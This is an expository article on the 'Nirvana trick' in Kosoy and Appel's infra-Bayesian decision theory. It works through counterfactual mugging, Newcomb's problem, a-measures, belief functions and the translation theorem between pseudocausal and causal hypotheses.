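The closest parallel is a variant that Benson-Tilsen analysed, in which the agent has no explicit chicken rule. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a set order and records the first one it can prove the action would yield. If it can refute an action, meaning prove that it won't take it, then it can prove any payoff for that action, because anything follows from a false supposition. It therefore records the first payoff in the order. Benson-Tilsen puts infinity first for every action, so the agent would value a refuted action at infinity and take it, which is impossible. The agent therefore can't refute any action, and it chooses the best of the true payoffs.

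Starting the search with the highest possible payoff works as well as starting with infinity. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would take 10 if the search for that action began with any payoff above 5, much as Ingrid one-boxed for any N above 1. But Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent of this kind that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs must start with infinity or the highest payoff to be sure of choosing well. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, part of the infra-Bayesian work, similarly lets Nirvana be either an infinite reward or a reward of 1 at every step forever.

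Soares and Fallenstein used the same ordering in a simpler procedure. It tries to prove that each action yields the best outcome, then the next best, and stops at the first proof. The procedure works when an agent applies it to itself, but can fail when the agent uses it to analyse another program. Suppose that a program always chooses Low, while High, Medium and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. If the procedure tests Medium before High, it recommends Medium, because it can prove that the program never chooses Medium and therefore that choosing it would yield 3. The program does not act on the recommendation, so nothing contradicts the false value.

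Both methods use infinity, but it would attract Benson-Tilsen's agent to an action the agent had refuted, whereas it deters Murphy from a false prediction. The similarity does not show that Kosoy took the idea from this work. She presented the trick as an application of incomplete models, her earlier framework for hypotheses that describe only some properties of the world.

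## Kosoy's guessing game, the first known version

Kosoy announced the trick in a comment on a page of short notes that she had started in October 2019. She wrote that she had "recently realized" that incomplete models offer a rather natural solution to every decision problem involving Omega. She describes the huge reward in that comment but doesn't name it. She uses the word "Nirvana" in her replies to readers, and in another comment in the thread she refers to the "predictor/Nirvana trick".

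Kosoy wrote the comment in October 2019 at the earliest. She probably wrote it before she and Appel published infra-Bayesianism in 2020, since she calls her agents "quasi-Bayesian" throughout and never uses the newer term. No earlier statement of the trick or use of "Nirvana" in this sense is known, though she may well have explained the idea to colleagues first.

### Incomplete models and quasi-Bayesian agents

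Kosoy had developed incomplete models in a 2017 paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*. An incomplete model specifies a property that the world may have and leaves everything else open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. For instance, someone forecasting a stream of bits might suspect that every second bit repeats the one before it. If that is true, the forecaster can learn to predict half the bits without finding a pattern in the other half.

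A quasi-Bayesian agent chooses actions using a prior over such incomplete models, whereas a Bayesian agent's prior is over complete ones. Kosoy's guarantee is that if the environment fits one of the models in the prior, the agent's expected utility converges to at least that model's maximin value. If the environment fits two of them, with maximin values of 3 and 5 per round, the agent ends up with at least 5 per round. The guarantee applies to very patient agents, which value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It also holds only for collections of models that an agent can learn, and Kosoy left identifying those collections to later work.

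She reads an incomplete model as a zero-sum game between the agent and Murphy, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model sets the rules, and Murphy decides whatever they leave open. This suits a world that contains Omega. The agent can't model how Omega makes its forecasts, but "Omega's forecasts about me come true" is a simple property, and the agent could exploit it if someone found a way to write it as a game against Murphy.

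### Murphy guesses in Omega's place

Kosoy's recipe replaces each of Omega's predictions with a guess that Murphy makes and the agent cannot observe directly. If the situation the guess is about comes up, the agent's action shows whether the guess was right. The agent gets an infinite or sufficiently large reward if the guess was wrong, and otherwise the game continues with its usual payoffs.

She worked this out for a repeated version of counterfactual mugging, with a prize of 1 and a payment of 0.1. Each round goes as follows:

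1. Murphy guesses either that the agent would pay if asked or that it would refuse.
2. A fair coin determines whether Omega asks for the payment.
3. If Omega does not ask, the agent receives 1 if Murphy guessed that it would pay and 0 if he guessed that it would refuse. Nothing tests the guess.
4. If Omega asks, the agent either pays 0.1 or refuses. If its choice contradicts Murphy's guess, it also receives 2.

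The agent perceives only its rewards and whether Omega is asking for payment, so a request looks the same to it whichever guess Murphy made.

An agent that always pays expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 per round if Murphy guesses it will pay, and ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 − 0.1) = 0.95 if he guesses it will refuse. An agent that always refuses expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 if Murphy guesses it will pay, and 0 if he guesses it will refuse.

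| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Paying has the better worst case, so the agent pays. The 0.45 is also what a payer earns per round on average from an accurate Omega, or 450 over 1,000 rounds, while a refuser earns nothing.

Without the extra 2, a maximin agent would refuse, because paying would be worth 0.45 or −0.05 and refusing would be worth 0.5 or 0. The −0.05 comes from a Murphy who takes the payer's money when the coin lands one way and withholds the prize when it lands the other, but an accurate Omega never treats a payer like that.

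When the request comes, the agent could save 0.1 by refusing. But if its policy were to refuse every request, Murphy would guess "refuse" every time and the agent would never get a prize.

Here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, a false guess comes to light only when Omega asks, so the less often Omega asks, the larger the reward for a false guess must be. Call the reward B. A payer whom Murphy takes for a refuser expects B/2 − 0.05. Any B above 0.1 therefore makes the agent pay, but the agent gives paying its correct value of 0.45 only if B is at least 1. If Omega asked in one round out of ten, B would have to be at least 9 for the agent to get the value right, and if Omega asked in one round out of a hundred, at least 99. In general, if Omega asks with probability p, B must be at least (1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. An infinite reward is enough for every p above zero.

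Kosoy thought the construction would also work for logical counterfactual mugging, in which Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent cannot easily check, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. She argued that such digits are pseudorandom, meaning that the agent cannot tell them from random ones, so it should treat them like coin flips. She had a separate framework for agents with an attached computer that could calculate the digit. She held that the best strategy stays the same for them, because it depends on how much the agent could have computed without the machine.

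A reader then asked about Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out Omega's prediction before it chooses. The agent may then treat the prediction as settled and take both boxes, and a less powerful Omega can still foresee this by general reasoning. Kosoy replied that agents in her other framework can learn whether they do better by predicting or by being predictable, but she gave no worked example.

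Kosoy later made a broader claim, telling AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes". She mentioned Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging among those that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had written about. The guessing game supports her claim for those two, at least when Omega makes its request often enough for someone to catch a false guess.

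### A description that already contains the counterfactuals

The reader who had asked about Agent Simulates Predictor summarized the proposal as saying that the agent need not believe the predictor would be right whatever the agent did, since the agent can assume a reward for a wrong prediction and apply maximin. Kosoy broadly agreed but thought the summary understated the difference. She thought the belief that the predictor would be right whatever the agent did was not well defined, and that this was why timeless, updateless and functional decision theory had caused so much trouble.

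Another commenter recognised the difficulty from Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. If the driver never errs and the man would never pay, he will never reach town, so it is unclear what she is predicting when she predicts his behaviour there. The commenter had settled on treating the man as a function from inputs to outputs, and asking what the function would return given the impossible input "you are in town".

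Kosoy called this the crux of the problem. She said other researchers had tried to derive counterfactuals from an objective description of the universe, such as a program. A quasi-Bayesian agent learns a game against Murphy and never arrives at such a description. The game's rules already assign a result to every combination of guess and action, including those that never occur.

This makes the problem easier to handle, though someone still has to write the hypothesis in which a false guess brings a reward, or show that the agent's prior will contain it. The agent can then learn from experience whether that hypothesis holds, such as whether its payoffs match those of a world with an accurate predictor. It doesn't have to search the code of the universe for copies of itself.

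### Predictors that err and agents that toss coins

Kosoy's model of a fallible Omega, a perfect predictor plus random noise, also works in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the noise reverses one guess in ten when Omega decides whether to award the prize, but never affects the game's check of the guess. If Murphy guesses correctly, an agent that pays expects ½ × 0.9 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.40. Refusing sometimes wins the prize by mistake, but its expected value is only ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent still pays.

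With an error rate of e, paying is worth (1 − e)/2 − 0.05 and refusing is worth e/2, so the agent pays if e is below 0.45. Above that rate, Omega's forecasts are so close to coin flips that the better chance of a prize no longer makes up for the payments, and refusing is the better policy.

Kosoy's basic scheme leaves out randomising agents, which are harder to handle. An agent may still use an outside source of random numbers if its hypothesis describes the source as hidden from the rest of the environment.

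Kosoy also considered an Omega that forecasts how likely the agent is to take each action and acts on those probabilities. If Omega gives one-boxing a 50% chance, neither choice proves it wrong. Only a long record can count against it, so the reward has to depend on a statistical test. A strict test will sometimes reject an accurate Omega, and a lenient test will take a long time to reject an inaccurate one. She therefore proposed a family of hypotheses, each with its own threshold for the test. With probability 1, an accurate Omega should pass at all but finitely many of the thresholds, and a consistently inaccurate one should fail at all of them. At least one hypothesis in the family is then true of an accurate Omega, and the agent can learn it.

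In a later edit she described the test as a gambler who bets against Omega. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the gambler bets $1 in every round that the agent will one-box, at odds set by Omega's forecast. If Omega gave one-boxing a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent one-boxes and loses $1 when it two-boxes. If the agent's real probability of one-boxing is q, the gambler's average gain is

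q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1,

which is zero when the forecast is correct and positive when Omega underrates one-boxing. Hypothesis number n states that the gambler's winnings always stay below n.

If the agent always one-boxes, the gambler never loses a bet. He earns $1 from each forecast of 50%, so under hypothesis n Omega can make fewer than n such forecasts. If Omega fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's expected shortfall in a round is 100(1 − p), which is at most 100 times the gambler's gain in that round. The total shortfall therefore stays below 100n, however long the game lasts. With n = 10, the agent loses less than 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, so it averages more than 99.9 per round. In the long run, one-boxing guarantees an average of 100 per round. For other problems, Kosoy has the gambler bet that the agent will follow the strategy functional decision theory recommends.

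The flat $1 bets need a limit for the argument to hold in general. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in every round and Omega correctly forecasts 50% each time. The gambler's winnings then go up or down by $1 with equal probability, so they eventually exceed any bound, and every hypothesis in the family is false even though Omega is accurate. The problem disappears if the gambler starts with a fixed amount of money and stops once he can't cover a bet. At fair odds, his chance of ever having n times his starting money is then at most 1/n, so with probability 1 his winnings have a finite ceiling. The change makes no difference for an agent that always one-boxes, because the gambler never loses to it.

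### Why assume the worst?

Averaging over Murphy's guesses fails in Kosoy's mugging game, as it did in Newcomb's problem. An agent that considered the two guesses equally likely would value paying at (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70 and refusing at (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, so it would refuse. It would pay only if it put the chance of a "pay" guess below 47.5%, which means thinking that Omega probably expected it to refuse. The trick therefore needs maximin, but this does not show that maximin is a sensible rule, and one commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should adopt it.

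Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, asked her a related question in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) about what an agent would lose by simply averaging over its set of distributions. Kosoy began with a technical problem. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, it is unclear what such an average would be. An agent can weight two candidate distributions equally, but if it knows nothing about half the bits in an infinite stream, it has no comparably natural way to weight all the distributions those bits might have.

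In the 2019 thread, her main defence was the guarantee that a quasi-Bayesian agent can exploit any true property it understands. She supported this with an argument about how designers state their goals. Suppose a designer wants the agent to earn at least some amount f(μ) in each environment μ, at least in the long run. Using π for the agent's policy and U for its utility, the requirement is

expected value of U when π meets μ ≥ f(μ), for every μ,

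in the limit as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy observed that when an agent learns incomplete models, in a generalised form that can set a different floor for each environment, it meets requirements of exactly this shape.

Many other goals have the same form, including some that look like alternatives to maximin. One is minimax regret, which tells an agent to minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best achievable result. If V(μ) is the best result any policy could achieve in μ, and f(μ) is now the shortfall the designer will accept there, the agent has to earn at least V(μ) − f(μ). This floor again depends only on the environment. So does the floor set by requiring the agent to do at least as well as some fixed reference policy, which is whatever that policy would earn. A designer who finds maximin too pessimistic can therefore get a less pessimistic agent by choosing different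 floors.

With Nirvana, the floor can also depend on the agent's own policy. Kosoy introduces a predictor that guesses the policy, sets the floor according to the guess, and uses the reward to force the guess to be accurate. A designer can then require that a particular kind of change F would not improve the policy π, by setting the floor at what F(π) would earn in its place. A designer can also exclude policies that would take too much computation. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the floor for those policies is 1, they meet the requirement only by earning the maximum. Neither use requires an Omega in the world, because the predictor is only a way to write a requirement that refers to the policy it applies to.

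Kosoy admitted that a framework general enough to express almost any goal gives little guidance on how an agent should behave. She saw it as a starting point, to be followed by proofs about which classes of hypotheses agents can learn, and with how much data and computation. Her argument makes a good case for using maximin as a common language for performance guarantees. It is less useful for explaining why a person facing a one-off choice should plan for the worst, because the guarantees are about long-run learning.

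### Evidential decision theory in disguise?

A reader of a later introduction to infra-Bayesianism suspected that the trick was evidential decision theory under another name, and that the imagined reward was a disguised way of assigning zero probability to worlds where Omega errs.

The writer of the introduction agreed about Newcomb's problem but replied that the two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential agent refuses to pay. In a single round with Kosoy's payoffs, that agent can expect 0 before the coin toss, while one that follows her maximin policy can expect 0.45. The difference is less clear when the game repeats, since an evidential agent might take paying now as a sign that it will pay, and so win prizes, in later rounds.

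The reply is correct, but the reward does not explain the difference. An evidential theorist who chose a complete policy before the coin toss, with the same certainty about Omega, would expect 0.45 from paying and 0 from refusing, and so would pay too. The objector is right that the reward by itself has the same effect as zero credence that Omega errs.

The introduction's author also replied that a full distribution over possible worlds would be too large for anyone to hold in their head, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of possible worlds. This difference remains even if the evidential theorist chooses whole policies. Suppose the agent knows only that Omega asks for payment with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. An evidential theorist has to choose one probability, or assign weights to all those in the range, before calculating anything. The maximin agent can use the range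 directly. When Murphy guesses correctly, paying is worth 1 − 1.1p, which is lowest at p = 0.6, so paying guarantees 0.34 and refusing guarantees 0. If the range went up to 0.95, paying would guarantee only −0.045, and the agent would refuse.

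## Nirvana as an observation in infra-Bayesianism

The guessing game requires writing a new game for each problem and deciding where it checks Murphy's guesses. In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel published a single procedure for turning a policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary ones, along with a theorem about which problems it suits.

Appel had planned only a short write-up of Kosoy's scattered notes on incomplete models. By his account, the mathematics did not work. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the write-up grew into five months of joint work. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the posts.

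### One environment for each policy

An ordinary environment takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy-dependent environment also takes the agent's whole policy. For every policy the agent could follow, the recipe makes a copy of the environment with that policy hard-coded as Omega's prediction. Each copy is an ordinary environment, since it no longer takes the agent's real policy as an input.

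The recipe then adds a rule to every copy that makes the next observation Nirvana if the agent takes an action that the hard-coded policy would not have taken at that point. In this version, Nirvana is an observation that may occur at any time, ends the history and counts as infinite reward.

Suppose the agent sees a fair coin flip before it plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on both heads and tails. The agent has four possible policies, so Murphy has four environments to choose from.

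| Agent's policy | Hard-coded policy is the same | Hard-coded policy is any other |
|---|---|---|
| One-box on both | 100 | ∞ |
| One-box on heads, two-box on tails | 0.5 | ∞ |
| Two-box on heads, one-box on tails | 0.5 | ∞ |
| Two-box on both | 1 | ∞ |

Two different policies must disagree on heads or on tails, so if the hard-coded policy differs from the agent's, the agent goes to Nirvana at least half the time. Its expected reward is then infinite, so Murphy always picks the environment whose hard-coded policy matches the agent's, and the agent one-boxes on both heads and tails.

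As in Kosoy's 2019 version, the environment's probabilities include the error rate of a fallible Omega, and the agent reaches Nirvana only by departing from the hard-coded policy.

Kosoy and Appel require that very late changes to a policy have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows Omega to fill the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because then a change of plan for round one million would empty the box today. Without this condition there might be no best policy. For example, Omega might pay the agent today only if the agent will burn a dollar on some later day. An agent that discounts the future gains a little each time it postpones burning the dollar, but if it postpones forever, it gets nothing.

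They also restrict the agent to deterministic policies, because a private coin would again let it contradict any prediction with some probability, making its expected reward infinite. Diffractor moves the coin into the environment instead. The agent deterministically chooses what request to send to a random number generator, then acts on the bits it receives. The environment's description specifies whether the generator is fair, biased, readable by Omega or missing altogether. This covers both an agent without a coin and one whose opponent can predict its choices but not its coin flips.

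### A-measures

In 2019, Kosoy represented hypotheses as sets of probability distributions. These are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it, as she told AXRP, but they don't specify how an agent can revise its beliefs after an observation without abandoning its plan.

To illustrate the problem, Diffractor describes an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, while on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

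| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen. Saying "heads" gets it 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets it 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer cares which it says, although its original plan depended on that choice.

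The agent has forgotten the reward each environment would have given on tails. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails", so that branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. When the agent adds these amounts to half of the reward it can get now, saying "heads" yields 1 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss.

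An a-measure stores this information. It is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is a constant of at least zero. If U gives the utility of each history, the value of the pair is

m(U) + b, where m(U) is the sum of m(h) × U(h) over all histories h.

After heads, COPY becomes a distribution scaled by 0.5 plus a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS becomes one scaled by 0.5 plus a constant of 0.25. Murphy now picks the a-measure with the lowest value.

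The scale factor matters when environments disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose one environment gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. An agent that updates them separately loses the information that the first gave it fifty times the probability. But keeping only the scale factors would make things worse. If both environments yield a utility of 0.6 in every history, their scaled values are 0.3 and 0.006, and Murphy would choose the environment that predicted the observation badly. The constants correct this by adding the expected utility from histories that did not happen, which is 0.3 for the first environment and 0.594 for the second, so both totals are 0.6.

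### Belief functions

A belief function Θ takes a policy and returns the set of a-measures the agent considers possible under it. Each a-measure is defined over the histories the policy could produce.

Counterfactual mugging with an accurate Omega gives a small example. As in Kosoy's guessing game, the prize is 1, the payment is 0.1, and Omega asks for payment half the time. Each policy has just one distribution, with scale 1 and constant 0:

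- Θ(pay) contains "asked, and pays" with probability ½ and "not asked, and gets the prize" with probability ½.
- Θ(refuse) contains "asked, and refuses" with probability ½ and "not asked, and gets no prize" with probability ½.

Kosoy and Appel prefer belief functions to sets of environments because different sets can represent the same belief. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and considers two environments, one that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. A third environment, which copies the agent's action, would look like the first to an agent that takes action 0 and like the second to an agent that takes action 1. Adding this third environment changes the set but not the belief function, and the agent could not detect the difference under any policy.

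Belief functions also cover partial policies, which say what the agent does only up to some point. The sets for finite partial policies must determine the sets for complete policies, and vice versa. This is one of nine conditions a belief function must meet before Kosoy and Appel call it a hypothesis. Two others concern Nirvana. First, whatever policy the agent follows, Murphy must have some option that avoids Nirvana entirely. Otherwise the agent would neglect everything else to pursue a reward that never comes. Second, if an option seems free of Nirvana at first but leads there later whatever the agent does, it must count as containing Nirvana from the start.

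The five-and-ten problem does not arise because a belief function gives values for every policy, including those the agent will not follow. The agent never needs to prove what would follow from an action it does not take.

### Causal and pseudocausal hypotheses

A causal hypothesis is a belief function Θ that comes from a set of ordinary environments, each with its own scale and constant. Formally, for every a-measure in Θ(π), some such environment must produce that a-measure under π and an a-measure in Θ(π′) under every other policy π′.

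The belief function for counterfactual mugging fails this test. An agent that would pay has a ½ chance of seeing the prize as its first observation, while an agent that would refuse has no chance of seeing it. In an ordinary environment, the two chances would have to be equal, because neither agent has acted yet.

It passes once the recipe has added Nirvana. The set now contains two environments. In the first, Omega asks for payment half the time and otherwise awards the prize, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the second, Omega asks for payment half the time and otherwise withholds the prize, and paying leads to Nirvana. Across the first and second environments, an agent that pays gets values of 0.45 and infinity, while an agent that refuses gets infinity and 0.

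Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is causal without Nirvana, at least if the agent sees nothing before it chooses. An environment in which 100 follows one-boxing and 1 follows two-boxing produces exactly the right histories. The trick is needed when what happens depends on parts of the policy beyond the actions the agent has already taken. In the coin version above, for example, the contents of the box after heads depend on what the agent would have done on tails.

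A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and meets a weaker condition. Suppose (m, b) is in Θ(π), and another policy π′ could also have produced every history to which m gives positive weight. Then (m, b) must also be in Θ(π′). So if two policies differ only in situations with probability zero under m, Murphy may use m against both or neither.

Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. The distribution for paying puts half its weight on a history in which the agent pays. A refuser could never produce that history, so the condition does not require Θ(refuse) to contain the distribution. The condition fails if Omega never asks for money but still rewards only those who would have paid. The distribution for a payer then puts all its weight on getting the prize. A refuser could also produce that history, so the condition would require Θ(refuse) to contain this distribution, even though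 refusers never win. Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis acausal if it is free of Nirvana and need not satisfy the condition.

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a reader's guide to the theory, admits to initial confusion that the condition allows a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and Omega is fallible. What the agent sees there plainly depends on its policy. But since Omega sometimes errs, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one, whatever its policy. Any difference between two policies therefore shows up in some history that can really occur.

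### The translation theorem

Kosoy and Appel proved that adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis makes it causal, and that removing Nirvana then recovers the original hypothesis exactly. They also proved that removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. Since every causal hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, adding Nirvana always makes it possible to express a pseudocausal problem as such a set.

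Cutting means discarding every a-measure that gives Nirvana positive weight. In counterfactual mugging, this leaves one option for the payer, worth 0.45, and one for the refuser, worth 0.

Adding Nirvana takes more work, because the construction starts from the belief function alone and has no list of hard-coded policies to consult. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take a partial policy that has not yet settled how the agent answers a request. It allows two distributions (and mixtures of them). In both, Omega asks half the time. Otherwise, one awards the prize and the other withholds it.
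2. Extend the partial policy to the policy of paying. Wherever the partial policy had stopped, attach the new action and then Nirvana. The distribution without a prize becomes "not asked, no prize" half the time and "asked, pays, Nirvana" the other half.
3. Add the results to the options that the policy of paying already had, and include all mixtures and limits.

Step 2 recovers the environment in which Omega had predicted a refusal. It also produces an option in which the agent receives both the prize and Nirvana, but Murphy has no reason to choose it.

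Because of such extras, cutting Nirvana from a causal hypothesis and then adding it back may not return the same belief function. The difference can't affect a decision, since by another of Kosoy and Appel's results, two hypotheses give the same worst-case value for every policy and every utility function if and only if their Nirvana-free parts are identical.

adamShimi counts the theorem among the most important philosophical results of infra-Bayesianism, because people who find policy-dependent problems bewildering can convert them into ordinary causal ones. The conversion does keep the problem's structure intact, though the bewildering part then reappears as an opponent who reads the agent's policy before choosing an environment.

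### What infinite reward costs

Kosoy and Appel chose infinite reward for Nirvana to cover as many of the problems UDT handles as possible. They repeatedly complain about the difficulties this causes, and note that most of these would disappear if Nirvana instead gave a reward of 1 at every step forever.

One problem with treating Nirvana as an observation involves negative weights. The theory adds to each set every point that could never lower its worst case, so that any two sets that behave alike are equal. Some of these points have measures with negative weights, which the theory allows if the constant b is large enough to compensate. For instance, a weight of −0.2 on some history with b = 0.2 contributes between 0 and 0.2 when utilities lie between 0 and 1. But if that history ends in Nirvana, the contribution is minus infinity. Murphy would pick that point against every policy, so the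 agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Kosoy and Appel forbid negative weights on Nirvana, even when a larger positive weight on Nirvana makes up for them, because allowing them would interact badly with updating. They add the harmless extra points only to the Nirvana-free part of each set, because adding them where Nirvana is present would make the sets for longer and shorter policies inconsistent with each other.

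An infra-Bayesian agent mixes the hypotheses in its prior by letting Murphy choose an a-measure from each and averaging his choices with the prior's weights. If the hypotheses are causal, the mixture can violate one of the conditions for a causal hypothesis. The remedy is to remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, mix the resulting pseudocausal hypotheses, and use the translation theorem to add Nirvana back.

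### Updating with Nirvana

When the agent observes a history h, it revises its hypothesis in four steps:

1. It fixes what its policy does, or would have done, everywhere except after h.
2. It discards every a-measure that gives positive weight to Nirvana on a history that does not begin with h.
3. In each remaining pair (m, b), it keeps only the part of m on histories that begin with h, and adds to b the utility that m would have yielded on all the others.
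4. It subtracts the same number c from every constant, and then divides every measure and constant by the same number P.

Here c is the value the agent could guarantee if everything after h were worth 0, and P is the most that guarantee could rise if everything after h were worth 1. P replaces the probability of h in Bayes's rule, and equals that probability when the hypothesis contains a single environment. Step 4 applies the same operation to every pair, so it never changes which action looks best.

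Counterfactual mugging shows what the other steps do. Suppose Omega has just asked for the payment. The environments with "pay" and "refuse" hard-coded both have scale ½. The first has constant 0.5, because half the time it would have awarded a prize of 1, and the second has constant 0. (The payoffs are unscaled, and step 4 is left out.) If the agent pays, the first is worth ½ × (−0.1) + 0.5 = 0.45 and the second is worth infinity. If it refuses, the first is worth infinity and the second 0. The worst case is therefore 0.45 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the coin toss, so the agent pays. Without the constants, it would compare −0.05 with 0 and refuse.

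Step 2 matters when Omega does not ask. Suppose the agent's policy was to pay. In the environment with "refuse" hard-coded, it would have reached Nirvana in the branch where Omega asks. Step 3 would move this infinite value into b, which must be finite. The agent therefore discards that environment first, leaving the one where it receives the prize. The agent loses nothing by doing so, because Murphy would never have chosen an environment with a chance of Nirvana.

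The main result about updating is dynamic consistency. If two policies differ only in what they do after h, their worst-case values have the same order after the update as at the start, including ties. The agent therefore never regrets an earlier plan because of what it has since observed, and would gain nothing by binding itself in advance.

One reader asked why this counts in the rule's favour, suggesting that once the coin has landed heads in the COPY example, the agent that no longer cares what it says might be right and its earlier self wrong. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes's rule, since nothing forces an agent to respect its earlier beliefs. She wanted consistency because she judges learning algorithms by guarantees stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She allowed that an agent may sometimes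 have reason to trust its later reasoning more, for example after running new computations.

The result describes what an ideal agent would do, but it is hard to follow in practice. adamShimi points out that the rule lets an agent decide as it goes along and still act as it would have committed to, but gives no way to calculate the utility of the histories that didn't happen. Step 1 requires the agent to know its whole policy for those histories, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that real agents don't.

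### Changes from the 2019 game

In the guessing game for counterfactual mugging, Murphy makes one guess, about what the agent will do if Omega asks. For the coin version of Newcomb's problem, a modeller would have to add separate guesses for heads and tails, with a test for each. A hard-coded policy contains these and any other guesses that Omega's behaviour might depend on, and one rule tests them all.

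Hard-coding also changes the treatment of random choices. No single action can refute a forecast of 50%, so in 2019 Kosoy needed a gambler and a long record of bets to detect an Omega that misjudged the agent's probabilities. In the 2020 version, the agent requests specific odds from the random number generator, and that request is itself a definite action. If Omega has predicted a different request, the agent contradicts the prediction immediately.

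Murphy became more abstract between 2019 and 2020. Kosoy described the 2019 model as a zero-sum game in which Murphy makes moves, whereas in 2020 Murphy stands for taking a minimum over a set of a-measures. When a reader suggested that the agent might destroy useful resources to keep Murphy from getting them, Appel warned against imagining a real enemy and explained that a hypothesis is just a set of possibilities, and any policy has to do well across that set.

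Kosoy's 2019 comment presented the trick as a way to model any problem involving Omega, and supported this with worked examples. The largest change is that the translation theorem identifies which problems ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent, namely the pseudocausal ones. Besides Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, Kosoy and Appel list Death in Damascus, in which Death waits in whichever city it predicted its victim would choose, and XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends a demand for money only if either the recipient's house has termites or the recipient will pay, but not both.

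Another theorem connects the theory to UDT. Given a set of policy-dependent environments that meet the condition on late changes, Kosoy and Appel can construct a hypothesis, possibly an acausal one, under which the best policies are exactly those with the best worst case over the set. If the set has one member, these are the policies an updateless agent would choose. Kosoy and Appel call their survey of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already holds the right hypothesis and doesn't ask whether the agent could learn it.

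The update rule is also new. A quasi-Bayesian agent that held only sets of distributions could follow a policy it had fixed at the start, but had no consistent way to reconsider after each observation.

### Why not cross out the false predictions?

A sceptical reader of the theory asked why anyone should assign infinite value to false predictions, which a minimum will then ignore, when it would be simpler to cross them out by hand. The reader suspected circular reasoning, in which someone assumes that Omega is right and then presents the assumption as a discovery.

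The translation theorem implies that an agent makes the same decisions in a pseudocausal problem with or without Nirvana, because only the Nirvana-free part of a hypothesis affects its worst-case values. In counterfactual mugging without Nirvana, for example, the agent compares 0.45 with 0 and pays, and the calculation involves no infinite values. Kosoy and Appel tell readers who regard Nirvana as an ugly hack to remove it and work with the belief function directly, as they do themselves when mixing hypotheses.

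Removing the false predictions leaves the agent without a fixed set of environments. The possibility that Omega withholds the prize must be removed if the agent would pay and kept if it would refuse, so the remaining possibilities depend on the agent's policy. A belief function assigns each policy its own set of possibilities. Using one fixed set of ordinary environments for every policy in such a problem requires Nirvana.

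Keeping Nirvana preserves the usual format of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards as it alternates between acting and observing. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that the belief "Omega will predict what I do" is not a legitimate hypothesis in that format. Nirvana produces the same behaviour but only requires the environment to compare the agent's latest action with the hard-coded one, which an ordinary environment can do. The agent will also never observe anything that contradicts the imagined reward, because an accurate Omega never makes the mistake that would trigger it.

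Nirvana also limits which cases the modeller can rule out. A modeller who removes cases by hand can delete any false prediction, even one that no action by the agent could reveal as false, as when Omega never asks for the payment. In a set of ordinary environments, Nirvana can only follow an action that contradicts the prediction. The modeller therefore has to specify how an action would reveal the error, and the construction fails if no action could.

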